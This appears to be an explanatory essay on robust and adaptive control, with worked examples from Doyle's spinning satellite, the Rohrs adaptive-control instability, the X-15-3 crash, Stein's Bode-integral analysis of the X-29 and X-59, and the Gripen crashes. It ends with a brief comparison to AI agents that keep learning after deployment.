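Since S + T = 1, S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency. Suppose the engineer requires that the delay loop never more than double a disturbance at any frequency, so W₁ = ½. With the exact size of the delay error as W₂, the condition holds for K up to 6.4. With the real delay, the loop meets the requirement for K up to 7.0, so describing the error only by its size lowers the allowed gain by about 9 percent. The performance requirement lowers it far more, since stability alone would allow K up to 15.7.

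*H-infinity design* turns these tests into a method for finding controllers. The H-infinity norm of a stable system is its largest gain at any frequency. In 1981, Zames posed the problem of finding the controller that minimises the largest value of |W₁S|. LQG minimises an average over random noise, while H-infinity design minimises the worst case over all frequencies. Designers often combine |W₁S| and |W₂T| as √(|W₁S|² + |W₂T|²) instead of adding them, because this is easier to optimise and differs from the sum by a factor of at most √2.

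The engineer has to use judgment in choosing the weights. MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* starts with three, for S, T and control effort. They require S to be below 0.001 at the lowest frequencies and T to be below 0.01 at the highest. If the smallest achievable norm is above 1, no controller meets all the requirements, and the engineer has to relax one of them. Some requirements are incompatible, partly because lowering S at some frequencies raises it at others.

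The method can also show that no controller will pass the test for a given plant. Suppose a plant's errors grow on their own as e^(at), as the lean of a balanced broomstick does. For any controller that stabilizes the plant, T equals 1 at s = a, so the peak of |WT| over all frequencies is at least |W(a)|. If |W(a)| is 1 or more, no controller passes. With a = 5 per second, Mirkin's results mean that the crude weight allows an uncertain delay of up to 0.2 seconds, and a closely fitted weight allows up to 0.34 seconds. The true limit is no higher than 0.4 seconds for any controller.

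The mathematics of robust control has put people off. Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* that robust control brings its own computational and conceptual difficulties and that universities seldom teach it, and he isn't sure Berkeley ever does. The controllers are also optimal only for the weights supplied, so a designer can satisfy every inequality and still dislike how the loop behaves.

### The satellite and errors in two loops at once

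A single disc poorly describes the uncertainty in a plant with several separate sources of error. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* presents an example that Doyle published in 1978. A cylindrical satellite spins about its long axis, and a controller applies two torques to regulate its rotation about the other two axes. The spin strongly couples these two axes, so motion about one drives motion about the other, and the sensors mix the two rotations just as strongly. In the nominal model, feedback makes the two couplings cancel exactly, and each axis behaves like a simple, separate system with a time constant of one second.

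An engineer who tests either loop while the other stays at its nominal value finds an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees.

Now let the first actuator be stronger than modelled by a fraction δ₁ and the second by a fraction δ₂. The speeds at which errors grow or decay are the roots of

s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + (1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂) = 0,

and the satellite is stable if both brackets are positive. When only one actuator is wrong, the product δ₁δ₂ is zero and the brackets stay positive unless the actuator stops working altogether. When both are wrong in the same direction, the product is positive and helps. But if one is 10 percent weak and the other 10 percent strong, the last bracket equals 1 − 1.01, which is negative, and the satellite is unstable.

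At 10 percent, one root is +0.005, so errors take more than two minutes to double. At 20 percent, errors nearly triple every second. MathWorks calculates that the satellite can become unstable if the two gains vary independently by more than a factor of about 1.105, or if the two phases vary independently by more than 5.7 degrees.

Doyle's *structured singular value*, written μ, measures how vulnerable a feedback loop is to errors in its model. The engineer first lists the separate errors and where each enters, which determines the structure of the error matrix Δ. A single number may multiply every channel equally, each channel may have its own error, or any input may leak into any other. μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ with that structure that destabilizes the loop, so a large μ means that a small error can destabilize it. If Δ may be any matrix, requiring μ to stay below 1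 is the same as the small-gain test.

How much model error a system can tolerate depends heavily on the error's structure. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a two-channel matrix example in which the system tolerates an error of size 2 if the same error multiplies both channels, but only 0.004 if the channels can leak into each other. Recht's everyday example is an espresso machine with one control loop for water temperature and another for pressure. Someone can tune each loop separately, but the loops interact with each other and with how finely the barista grinds the coffee.

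NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop slides, gives an example that contrasts with the satellite. The plant has two inputs, and the second strongly affects the first output. Each loop alone again has an infinite gain margin, but here independent gain errors in both loops don't destabilize the plant either. Leakage between the loops does. If a fifth of the first command reaches the second actuator with its sign reversed, the loop oscillates without dying down. The design is fragile only if such leakage can happen, and NASA leaves the engineer to decide whether the error is "physically meaningful".

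Another of NASA's examples concerns a flexible structure that resonates at 13 radians per second with very little damping. One controller acts weakly at high frequencies. The other includes a *notch*, a filter tuned to cancel the resonance, and is twice as fast. The notch controller has the larger phase margin, 65 degrees against 55. But if the frequency and damping of the resonance can both be wrong, the notch controller is guaranteed stable only for errors up to 3.7 percent, compared with 63 percent for the slower controller. The μ analysis shows that the notch controller relies on one exact number in the model, and avoiding that reliance halves the speed.

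NASA also analyzes the spinning satellite with a different controller. The uncertainty set allows the spin rate to be off by 10 percent and the two actuators by 10 and 20 percent at low frequencies, with larger errors at high frequencies. The loop stays stable for errors up to 2.2 times as large as these. The fragility in Doyle's example therefore came from its controller, and a better one exists. The errors still reduce performance, raising the peak sensitivity from 1.13 on the nominal model to 2.16 for the worst plant in the set.

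The exact value of μ is usually hard to compute, so software returns an upper and a lower bound. In NASA's examples, these bounds are within about 1 percent of each other. The same software checks robust performance by adding a fictitious block of uncertainty between the disturbance and the error, because a loop that stays stable with this block also meets its performance limit.

### What lies outside the set

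The guarantee doesn't cover plants outside the set. With K = 14, the delay loop passes the exact test for delays of up to 0.1 seconds. If the real delay is 0.12 seconds, the true limit on K falls to 13.1 and the loop is unstable.

Some assumptions are easier to miss than the size of W. Dahleh and colleagues point out that the usual uncertainty sets assume every unstable mode of the real plant is also a mode of the nominal model. If the engineer's model omits a slowly growing unstable mode, the stability guarantee doesn't apply, however large W is. These sets also contain only linear plants, so an actuator that reaches its limit and stops responding can invalidate the analysis. The small-gain theorem also holds for nonlinear systems, but the engineer has to bound the nonlinear part separately.

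The calculation also takes the objective as given, as with the shower set to 60 degrees. It assigns no uncertainty set to the performance weight W₁.

Engineers therefore have to choose the set well, and measurements help less than one might hope. In *Reticulating Splines*, from April 2026, Recht notes that an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, which makes its parameters impossible to separate. Suppose each new state is A times the old one plus B times the command, and the command is always −0.5 times the state. A robot with A = 1 and B = 1 halves its state at every step. So does one with A = 1.5 and B = 2. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish them. Under a new controller that commands −1.5 times the state, the first robot settles and the second becomes unstable. (An engineer can separate the two by adding a known test signal to the command,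 if it is safe to disturb the robot.)

Much of robotics now relies on simulators instead of uncertainty sets. Developers train a controller in simulation, then transfer it to the real machine. Since they don't know the machine's exact parameters, they draw new ones at random for each run so that the controller performs well on average. Recht regards this as an old form of optimal control and asks what the right distribution would be for something like the friction of a floor. He adds that a more accurate simulation does not reliably help. A paper presented in his seminar found that a simple, inaccurate car model worked as well for autonomous driving as a more accurate one.

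Random sampling is also slow to find rare combinations. If each of the satellite's two actuator gains is off by a random amount of up to 10 percent, only about one combination in 40,000 is unstable. Ten thousand simulations would miss the problem more than three times out of four, while the structured test finds it in one calculation. Even a rare, slow instability matters because each satellite keeps the same pair of actuators, and if their errors form an unstable combination, it is unstable all the time. Some developers respond by using the simulator to search for difficult parameters and training on those. This is again worst-case design, which planners also apply to Markov decision processes, but without proof that the search has found the worst case.

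Recht writes that people hate robust control because "it gives them conservative policies". Programmers are used to writing a few tests, releasing the product and fixing what breaks. They do the same with robots, adding the missing effect to the simulator after each failure. Recht admits that this has worked well so far, though it exasperates older control theorists.

In the delay example, the complaint that robust control is too cautious applies mostly to how the uncertainty was described, since a weight that fits the error more closely recovers most of the lost gain. But an engineer can write down the error curve of a delay, and nobody has a comparable curve for a robot's foot landing on loose gravel. An uncertainty set large enough to be safe there may rule out every useful controller. Developers who patch failures as they appear avoid this problem, but they have to be able to tolerate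 the failures.

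## Controllers that learn as they act: the Rohrs example and the X-15 crash

An engineer who cannot say in advance how far the plant may differ from the model might use an *adaptive controller*, which changes its own gains while it runs, based on the errors it measures. A cruise control of this kind could adjust to a heavily loaded car after a few hills, and nobody would have to list the possible loads. By 1980 control theorists had proved that several such controllers are stable. Their proofs assumed that the model's equations had the right form and that only the coefficients were unknown, which is not true when the model omits a lag.

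### Copying a reference model

In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer describes the desired behaviour as a small simulated system, the *reference model*, which receives the same command as the plant. The controller adjusts its gains until the plant's output matches the reference model's.

The best-known test of the method is in Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their nominal plant is 2/(s + 1), a single lag of one second with a gain of two. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), which responds three times as fast and settles exactly at the command. The controller computes

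u = k_r·r + k_y·y,

where r is the command and y the measured output. If k_r is 1.5 and k_y is −1, the nominal plant matches the reference model perfectly. A controller that doesn't know these values can look for them with two rules:

dk_r/dt = (y_m − y)·r

dk_y/dt = (y_m − y)·y.

Here y_m is the output of the reference model. When the plant's output is too low and the command is positive, the first rule raises k_r, which pushes the output up.

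On the nominal plant these rules always work. Add the squared output error to twice the squared errors in the two gains. The total falls at a rate of six times the squared output error, so it can never grow, and the output error has to die away whatever gains the controller started with. (The gains themselves need not reach 1.5 and −1. They stop moving once the outputs match.)

The general proofs require the designer to know the plant's *relative degree*, the order of the denominator in its equation minus the order of the numerator. Each unit of relative degree adds as much as 90 degrees of phase lag at high frequencies. The proofs depend on the output error never lagging a gain correction by more than 90 degrees, and a designer who knows the relative degree can arrange the adaptation to stay within that limit. Rohrs and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the designer knows this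 number, because models of physical systems are least accurate about phase at high frequencies.

### Two lags of a fifteenth of a second

The plant they simulated was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor behaves almost exactly like two extra lags of a fifteenth of a second each, and it raises the relative degree from one to three. It would have little effect on a controller with fixed gains. The loop is stable for any k_y between −17 and 0.5, so at the intended value of −1 the gain margin is 17, far more than engineers normally require. At −17 the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

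Every run in the table started from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which are safe values if nothing changes them.

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts, unstable after about nine minutes |
| 0 | constant, 3 | k_y drifts, unstable after more than ten minutes |

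In another run they used less-damped extra dynamics, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), for which the limit on k_y is about −4.4. A disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t then destabilised the loop in roughly the same time as the much larger one in the fourth row. k_y drifted more slowly but had less far to go before reaching its limit.

### Why the adaptation has infinite gain

Rohrs and colleagues trace all these failures to one feature of the adjustment rules. The controller multiplies the output error by a signal such as y, integrates the product to get a gain, and multiplies that gain by the same signal to get its command. Suppose the error and y both contain a sine wave of the same frequency. Unless the two waves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, their product has a nonzero average, and its integral grows for as long as the waves last. A small, steady error therefore produces an ever larger command.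 This part of the loop has infinite gain, measured as the largest ratio of output to input, so the small-gain theorem can never show that the loop is stable.

The older stability proofs avoided this problem by relying on phase alone. If the lag stays below 90 degrees, even an infinitely strong correction acts against the error. At 16.1 radians per second the real loop lags by 180 degrees, so the growing correction amplifies the error that caused it. In the first run, the loop became unstable while both gains were still well inside the range that would have been safe if they had stayed fixed.

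The slow failures come from a steady drift in k_y, during which the output appears to have settled until the end. With a constant command, the measured output is the command plus the remaining disturbance, and the output error is that remaining disturbance. The rule for k_y multiplies the two, so it contains the square of the remaining disturbance, which is never negative and pushes k_y steadily downwards, towards stronger feedback. Halving the remaining disturbance makes the drift four times slower but does not stop it. Rohrs and colleagues found no disturbance frequency without this drift under a constant command.

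Filtering doesn't solve the problem either. Filtering the plant's output leaves the mechanism intact, and filtering the error makes commands dangerous at a lower frequency.

### Åström's and Anderson's replies

In a 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. They also corrected errors in their first simulations that two other researchers had found. By 1985 they had softened their conclusion, writing that engineers could consider the algorithms where a "safety net" existed, such as a known stable controller to switch to.

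The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, who accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not explain the whole problem. He blamed the command signal, r. When r is constant, the output settles at the command for every pair of gains with k_r + k_y = 0.5. The ideal pair, 1.5 and −1, and the unstable pair, 18.5 and −18, both satisfy this equation. The controller therefore has one equation for two unknowns, and small disturbances move the gains along the line of solutions until the loop becomes unstable.

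A signal rich enough to determine n parameters is *persistently exciting* of order n. A constant has order one and a sine wave has order two, so a sine wave can determine both gains, but its frequency matters. The next table gives the gains that make the real plant match the reference model exactly at a single frequency.

| Frequency of the command (radians per second) | k_r | k_y |
|---|---|---|
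| 1 | 1.69 | −1.26 |
| 8 | 1.28 | −5.1 |
| 16.1 | 0 | −17.0 |

A slow command leads the controller to gains close to the intended ones. With a command at 16.1 radians per second, the omitted lags dominate, and the only gains that match the reference model are on the edge of instability. Åström therefore recommended commands that are low in frequency and large enough to outweigh the noise. Rohrs and colleagues had read the early work on excitation and were less hopeful. They warned that excitation may protect against only an extremely small amount of modelling error, and called it one part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff".

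Twenty years later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, described the example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. That is a fair objection to the 1983 wording, but the 1985 paper claims only that the published algorithms are likely to fail if built exactly as published. Anderson doesn't defend those algorithms. He thinks practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and he explains several other failures that nobody had expected.

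One of these is *bursting*, in which an uninformative command lets the gains wander until the loop becomes unstable and the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation contains the information that the command lacked, so the controller quickly relearns good gains and the output settles. Then the wandering starts again. The output therefore has long quiet periods and occasional violent episodes with no obvious cause. Persistent excitation prevents bursting by keeping the gains from wandering.

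Anderson also warns that a model learned from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. Recht gives a simple example of two robots that behave identically under one controller and differently under another. If an adaptive algorithm switches to a controller very different from the one in use when its data was collected, it may destabilise the plant, even though the new controller works perfectly on the learned model.

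### Making adaptation safer

If the engineer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative the command is. When it carries too little information, the controller can add a small test signal or stop adapting. Åström reported in 1985 that several practical systems already did something like this, and summed up the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data".

Slower adaptation also helps, within limits. If the gains change much more slowly than the loop responds, each adjustment reflects the loop's settled behaviour, and engineers can predict how the gains will change. But under a constant command, halving the adaptation rate only doubles the time to failure.

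Other remedies change the adjustment rules. With *leakage*, the controller continually pulls each gain towards a preset value, which opposes the drift but also keeps the gains from reaching their ideal values when the model is exact. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) proposed a modified rule and proved that all signals stay bounded if they start within a region whose size depends on the unmodeled dynamics. A later approach, *projection*, keeps the gains within fixed bounds. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to remove the restriction on starting conditions for linear plants whose states the controller can measure.

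In the Rohrs example, preventing k_y from falling below −5 would stop its slow drift long before it reached −17. But to choose −5, the engineer has to know roughly how fast the omitted lags are. An uncertainty set contains this kind of information, and adaptation was supposed to make it unnecessary.

*L1 adaptive control* describes a design that puts a filter between the fast adaptation and the plant. The controller can then learn as quickly as its hardware permits, and engineers can use ordinary robust control methods to choose a filter that balances performance against robustness. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes another modified rule, whose robustness margins engineers can calculate for any starting condition. With this rule, adaptation has an advantage over fixed gains whenever the effect of the unmodeled dynamics is small. These results show that adaptive control can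 be made robust by bounding what the model leaves out.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to 354,200 feet and more than six times the speed of sound. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air but almost useless at peak altitude, so no single controller gain suited the whole flight. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

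The MH-96 was older and simpler than the algorithms Rohrs tested. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size, so it needed no measurement of air density. Pilots rated it about as highly as the fixed-gain controllers in most phases of flight and preferred it during re-entry, where it damped oscillations earlier.

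The method used the size of the oscillation to judge how close the aircraft was to instability, but this measure was sometimes unreliable. Electrical noise and turbulence looked like oscillation, so the controller lowered its gain when it should not have. When there was little motion, play in the mechanical linkages hid the oscillation, and the gain drifted too high until a disturbance made the controls shake. Large pilot commands could also hide the oscillation by saturating the electronics. On two flights before the accident, this drove the gain above its critical value, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a surface already moving at its maximum speed to control one could not move any faster to control the other.

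On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what happened. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams rocked the wings further than intended during a planned experiment, and the nose began to drift to the right. Ground controllers kept telling him that his heading was good. Near the top of the flight the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees off course, and on the way down it entered a spin at about Mach 5.

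Adams recovered from the spin after three turns, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and its controller. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading until the drift paused at about 15 degrees, then left its course near the peak and fell into a spin. The adaptive gain went into the same kind of oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They conclude that the fault had changed the aircraft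 so much that no gain available to the MH-96 could have saved it.

They also designed a modern replacement controller with a stability proof, and in simulation it completed the flight despite the same fault. They infer that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation doesn't support a claim that broad, because the proof already allows for a loss of control effectiveness and for actuators with known limits. The proof doesn't cover a pilot who has been misled by his instruments.

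Barshi and colleagues put much more weight on the equipment and the people around the controller. No one had been required to test how the experiment that arced would behave under flight conditions. The pilot's main attitude display had two modes that were easy to confuse, and he probably misread it. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Barshi and colleagues judge that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The MH-96 did not start the accident, but they attribute the break-up to the loads it produced.

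### Agents that keep learning after deployment

An AI agent that updates its policy while it works also learns from data that its own behaviour produces. If a delivery robot always takes one route, it learns almost nothing about the others, and an update can change what it would do on them without any sign in the results. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that such an agent has learned the right thing. In Rohrs's slow runs, the output looked settled for minutes while k_y was drifting. Developers can borrow several of the remedies: track what the agent has learned as well as how it performs, stop updates when the data are uninformative, limit how far the policy can move, and keep an older policy ready to take over.

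The comparison is loose in other ways. Rohrs's controller had two gains and no way to represent an extra lag, whereas a neural network with a memory of past inputs could learn to represent one. The drift also came from a learning rule that multiplies the error by the output, and other rules need not cause it. A developer who retrains an agent offline and tests each version before release breaks the fast feedback loop that Rohrs and colleagues analysed, though the training data still come from the earlier version.

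Adaptive control, like robust control, takes its objective as given, in this case a reference model. A robot with no penalty for breaking vases may learn from experience exactly when a vase will fall and still keep knocking vases over, unless it gets feedback that people mind.

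## The margins engineers accepted for the X-29 and X-59 aircraft

The X-15's adaptive controller kept the aircraft close to instability by design. Military specifications for flight control normally require a wide stability margin. The control loop must stay stable if its gain doubles or halves, a margin of 6 decibels in each direction, or if its phase lag grows by 45 degrees. Two later research aircraft, the X-29 and the X-59, could not meet these requirements in parts of their flight range, so engineers lowered them for both. A theorem that Hendrik Bode published in 1945 explains much of the difficulty.

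### A conservation law for sensitivity

The loop of three one-second lags described earlier weakens slow disturbances but amplifies every disturbance faster than 0.91 radians per second. Bode proved that feedback always involves a trade of this kind. If the plant and the controller are each stable on their own, then

∫ ln|S| dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where feedback amplifies them, so the two have to balance. An engineer who halves disturbances across a band one radian per second wide has to accept a doubling across another band of the same width, or an amplification of 7 percent across a band ten times as wide. The theorem requires a loop with a relative degree of at least two, which nearly every physical loop has.

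An unstable plant adds a fixed cost. If its errors grow by themselves as e^(pt), the equation becomes

∫ ln|S| dω = πp.

Engineers call p the *unstable pole*. Whatever the controller design, total amplification now has to exceed total reduction by πp. Gunter Stein worked at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software. In the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who has to put the dirt somewhere. With an unstable plant, there is extra dirt to begin with.

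The trade matters even for stable plants. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, describes how engineers tuned the controller of SORCE, a NASA satellite that measured sunlight. They first made the controller as fast as they could while keeping margins of about 8 decibels and 45 degrees. Most of the noise from the satellite's star trackers then fell in the band where the loop amplified disturbances, which made its pointing less accurate. Halving the controller's bandwidth improved the pointing and raised the margins to 15 decibels and 60 degrees.

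### Why the amplification has to fit into a limited band

Suppose an unstable pole is at 6 radians per second. The logarithm of the loop's disturbance amplification, integrated over frequency, must then equal 6π, or about 18.8. If the loop spreads this evenly over 40 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances by a factor of 1.6. Over 400 radians per second, the factor is only 1.05. Some theorists concluded that the integral doesn't really restrict designers, because they can spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies.

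Stein replied that even slight amplification requires precise control of the loop. For |S| to be 1.05, the loop gain L has to stay at a distance of 0.95 from −1. Because L is small at high frequencies, its phase must then be close to 180 degrees throughout the band, but a real plant's phase is hard to predict there.

Stein uses *available bandwidth* to mean the frequency up to which engineers can rely on the real loop to behave as designed. Beyond it, they can guarantee only that the loop gain falls off quickly. In terms of an uncertainty set, the available bandwidth covers the frequencies where the model's relative error is well below 100 percent. For the earlier plant with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds, it is only a few radians per second.

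A person balancing a broomstick on one hand faces the same limit. If all the mass is at the top, the unstable pole is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human controller at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, with the amplification spread evenly across the bandwidth, its smallest possible value is about 2.1 for a four-foot stick, 4.4 for a one-foot stick and 8.2 for a six-inch one. With amplification that high, a small imperfection in the person's reactions makes the loop unstable.

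### Stein's calculation for the X-29

The X-29 had wings that swept forward and small control surfaces called *canards* ahead of them. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. They wanted the X-29 to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but lift moves forward when an aircraft slows down, so it was more unstable at subsonic speeds. At some of these speeds the unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, which made flying it by hand comparable to balancing a one-foot stick.

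Stein took the available bandwidth, Ω_a, to be 40 radians per second and wanted good control up to a *performance bandwidth*, Ω₁, of 3 radians per second. His idealised sensitivity curve rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a peak M at Ω₁, stays at M until Ω_a, and is 1 above that. The flat top keeps the peak as low as possible, because any dip would have to be offset by a higher point elsewhere.

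The rising part of the curve contributes Ω₁(ln M − 1) to the integral, and the flat part contributes (Ω_a − Ω₁) ln M. Setting their sum equal to πp gives

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ω_a].

For the X-29, the sensitivity peak is exp[(18.85 + 3)/40], or about 1.73, close to the value of about 1.75 that Stein reports. Nearly all of the excess over 1 comes from the aircraft's instability, since a stable aircraft with the same two bandwidths would have a peak of 1.08.

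A sensitivity peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2·arcsin(1/(2M)), which is 34 degrees here. To guarantee 45 degrees, the peak has to be below 1.31. With this formula, that would take either an unstable pole of 2.4 instead of 6 or twice the available bandwidth. A loop can have a larger phase margin than its peak guarantees, so Stein also worked out a loop that engineers could build, with nearly the same sensitivity curve, and its phase margin was 35 degrees.

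Several teams had already tried to design a controller for the X-29 with optimisation software, and none had found one that met the specification. In the spoken lecture, Stein recalled that the teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. He thought a short calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have shown that any controller would be marginal. The aircraft flew only with special relief from the specification. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times.

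### What held up when NASA checked

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer used detailed linear models of the X-29 to see whether the method would work for the X-59. Stein's figure of 40 radians per second was appropriate, but his reasons for it were wrong. He had attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. According to NASA's records, the first bending modes were at about 70 radians per second. The computer sampled each axis 40 times a second, not 80 as Stein thought, but this was still fast enough.

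The main limit was a lag in the hydraulic actuators, with a pole at 20.2 radians per second. In one of the models, the available bandwidth was about 25 without the sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration, and 16 with them. The designers then added a *lead network*, a filter that reduces phase lag around chosen frequencies, which raised the available bandwidth to 40. Grauer computed Bode's integral for all three versions and got the same value each time, as the conservation law requires. The available bandwidth, however, depended partly on the controller, whereas Stein had described it as a constraint that the hardware imposes before design begins.

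The next table lists Grauer's six models. An unstable aircraft has two gain margins because the loop fails if its gain is too low or too high. The fourth column shows the result of Stein's formula for each pole, using his values of 40 and 3 for the two bandwidths.

| Flight condition and controller | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak of S | Peak by Stein's formula | Gain margins (dB) | Phase margin (degrees) |
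|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach, digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −9.6, +13.5 | 49.2 |
| Landing approach, analog backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −6.6, +20.1 | 45.6 |
| Mach 0.7, digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | 1.3 | −8.6, +8.1 | 45.0 |
| Mach 0.7, analog backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | 1.4 | −8.0, +9.7 | 39.2 |
| Mach 0.9, digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | 1.6 | −6.8, +5.0 | 35.0 |
| Mach 0.9, analog backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −4.3, +6.4 | 35.4 |

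Margins generally shrink as the instability grows, as Stein said they must, and the phase margin at Mach 0.9 is very close to the 35 degrees he calculated. But the actual peaks are higher than his formula predicts, and at Mach 0.9 each controller misses the 6-decibel requirement in one direction. When Grauer fitted the formula to all six models together, the best fit for the available bandwidth was about 21 radians per second.

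The peak depends exponentially on the available bandwidth, so the teams would have had to agree on the bandwidth before the calculation could settle their arguments. This weakens Stein's claim that the calculation would have prevented them. Grauer thinks that engineers at the concept stage should probably have used the actuator pole of about 20, which gives a peak of 3.0 and makes the aircraft look nearly hopeless, whereas Stein's figure of 70 for the actuators gives 1.37 and makes it look almost acceptable. The integral does prove that better design software could not remove the limit that the instability imposes, which the teams had apparently not understood.

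### The X-59

NASA and Lockheed Martin designed the X-59 to fly faster than sound with a quieter sonic boom. It uses the same type of actuator as the X-29 and is about half as unstable, with a pole at about 3.1 radians per second in the worst case. But its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency, around 33 radians per second. This leaves too little room to add phase lead the way the X-29's designers did.

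The available bandwidth was again hard to guess. An engineer might estimate 25 radians per second from the hardware, and Stein's formula would then put the worst sensitivity peak between 1.5 and 2.2 for performance bandwidths from 1 to 10. But the peak rose to about 2.5 at some of the 203 flight conditions Grauer examined. The phase margin fell as low as about 30 degrees, and the gain margin as low as about 5 decibels. Fitting idealised curves to individual conditions didn't help much either, since two versions of the fit at one condition gave available bandwidths of 15.7 and 31.1.

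Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight into a design's limits but is too imprecise to set them. Engineers should still compute margins directly from detailed models and test many variations in simulation. The margins Grauer computed directly for the X-59 were acceptable, although below the standard military figures. Checks at the sensors and with several loops at once didn't reveal a hidden collapse in robustness like the one in Doyle's satellite example.

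### The Gripen and the limits of actuators

All of these margins describe a linear system, in which doubling the command doubles the response. Real actuators are limited in how far and how fast they can move. Suppose an unstable plant follows dx/dt = p·x + u, where the control u must stay between −U and U. Once x exceeds U/p, it keeps growing even with the control fully applied against it, so no controller can stabilise the plant from every starting point.

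A limit on how fast a control surface can move also reduces the available bandwidth when commands are large. The X-15's control surfaces moved at up to 26 degrees per second, so they could follow one-degree swings up to 26 radians per second but five-degree swings only up to about 5 radians per second. Stein offers this as a heuristic, because Bode's integral assumes a linear loop. For a pole of 3 radians per second and a performance bandwidth of 3, reducing the available bandwidth from 40 to 10 would raise the smallest possible peak from 1.4 to 3.5.

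Stein simulated his X-29 control loop with rate-limited actuators. Small commands produced large but stable overshoots. Larger commands drove the actuators to their maximum rate, and a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. A pilot just below that point would have had little warning.

On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The Gripen was unstable, and its errors grew about half as fast as the X-29's. When Stein gave his lecture that December, the official conclusions were not yet out, but the press had reported that the hardware worked and that the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. In notes added in 2003, Stein confirms that investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators.

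Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded. Stein had warned in his lecture that changing the control laws could help only to a limited extent. Designers can plan for a lower available bandwidth, but Bode's integral then implies worse performance, especially if the aircraft is unstable. Ruth and colleagues similarly note that stabilising a highly unstable vehicle can use up all the freedom the controller has. The remedy may then be to change the vehicle, with faster actuators, faster sampling or tighter control of its centre of gravity.

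### Flying with less than the standard margin

A team that lowers a requirement because it can't meet it might be fooling itself. For the X-29, a calculation at least showed that other controllers would face much the same limit. The X-59 team had a different argument. It started with the standard margins for military aircraft, which are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life. As the simulation models improved before the first flight, the team found those margins hard to meet in some conditions, and an engineering analysis produced lower ones suited to this aircraft and its mission. A single research aircraft doesn't need to allow for everything that might happen to a production fleet. But the team looked for this justification only after the design had trouble meeting the standard margins, so the lower ones needed checking against the real aircraft.

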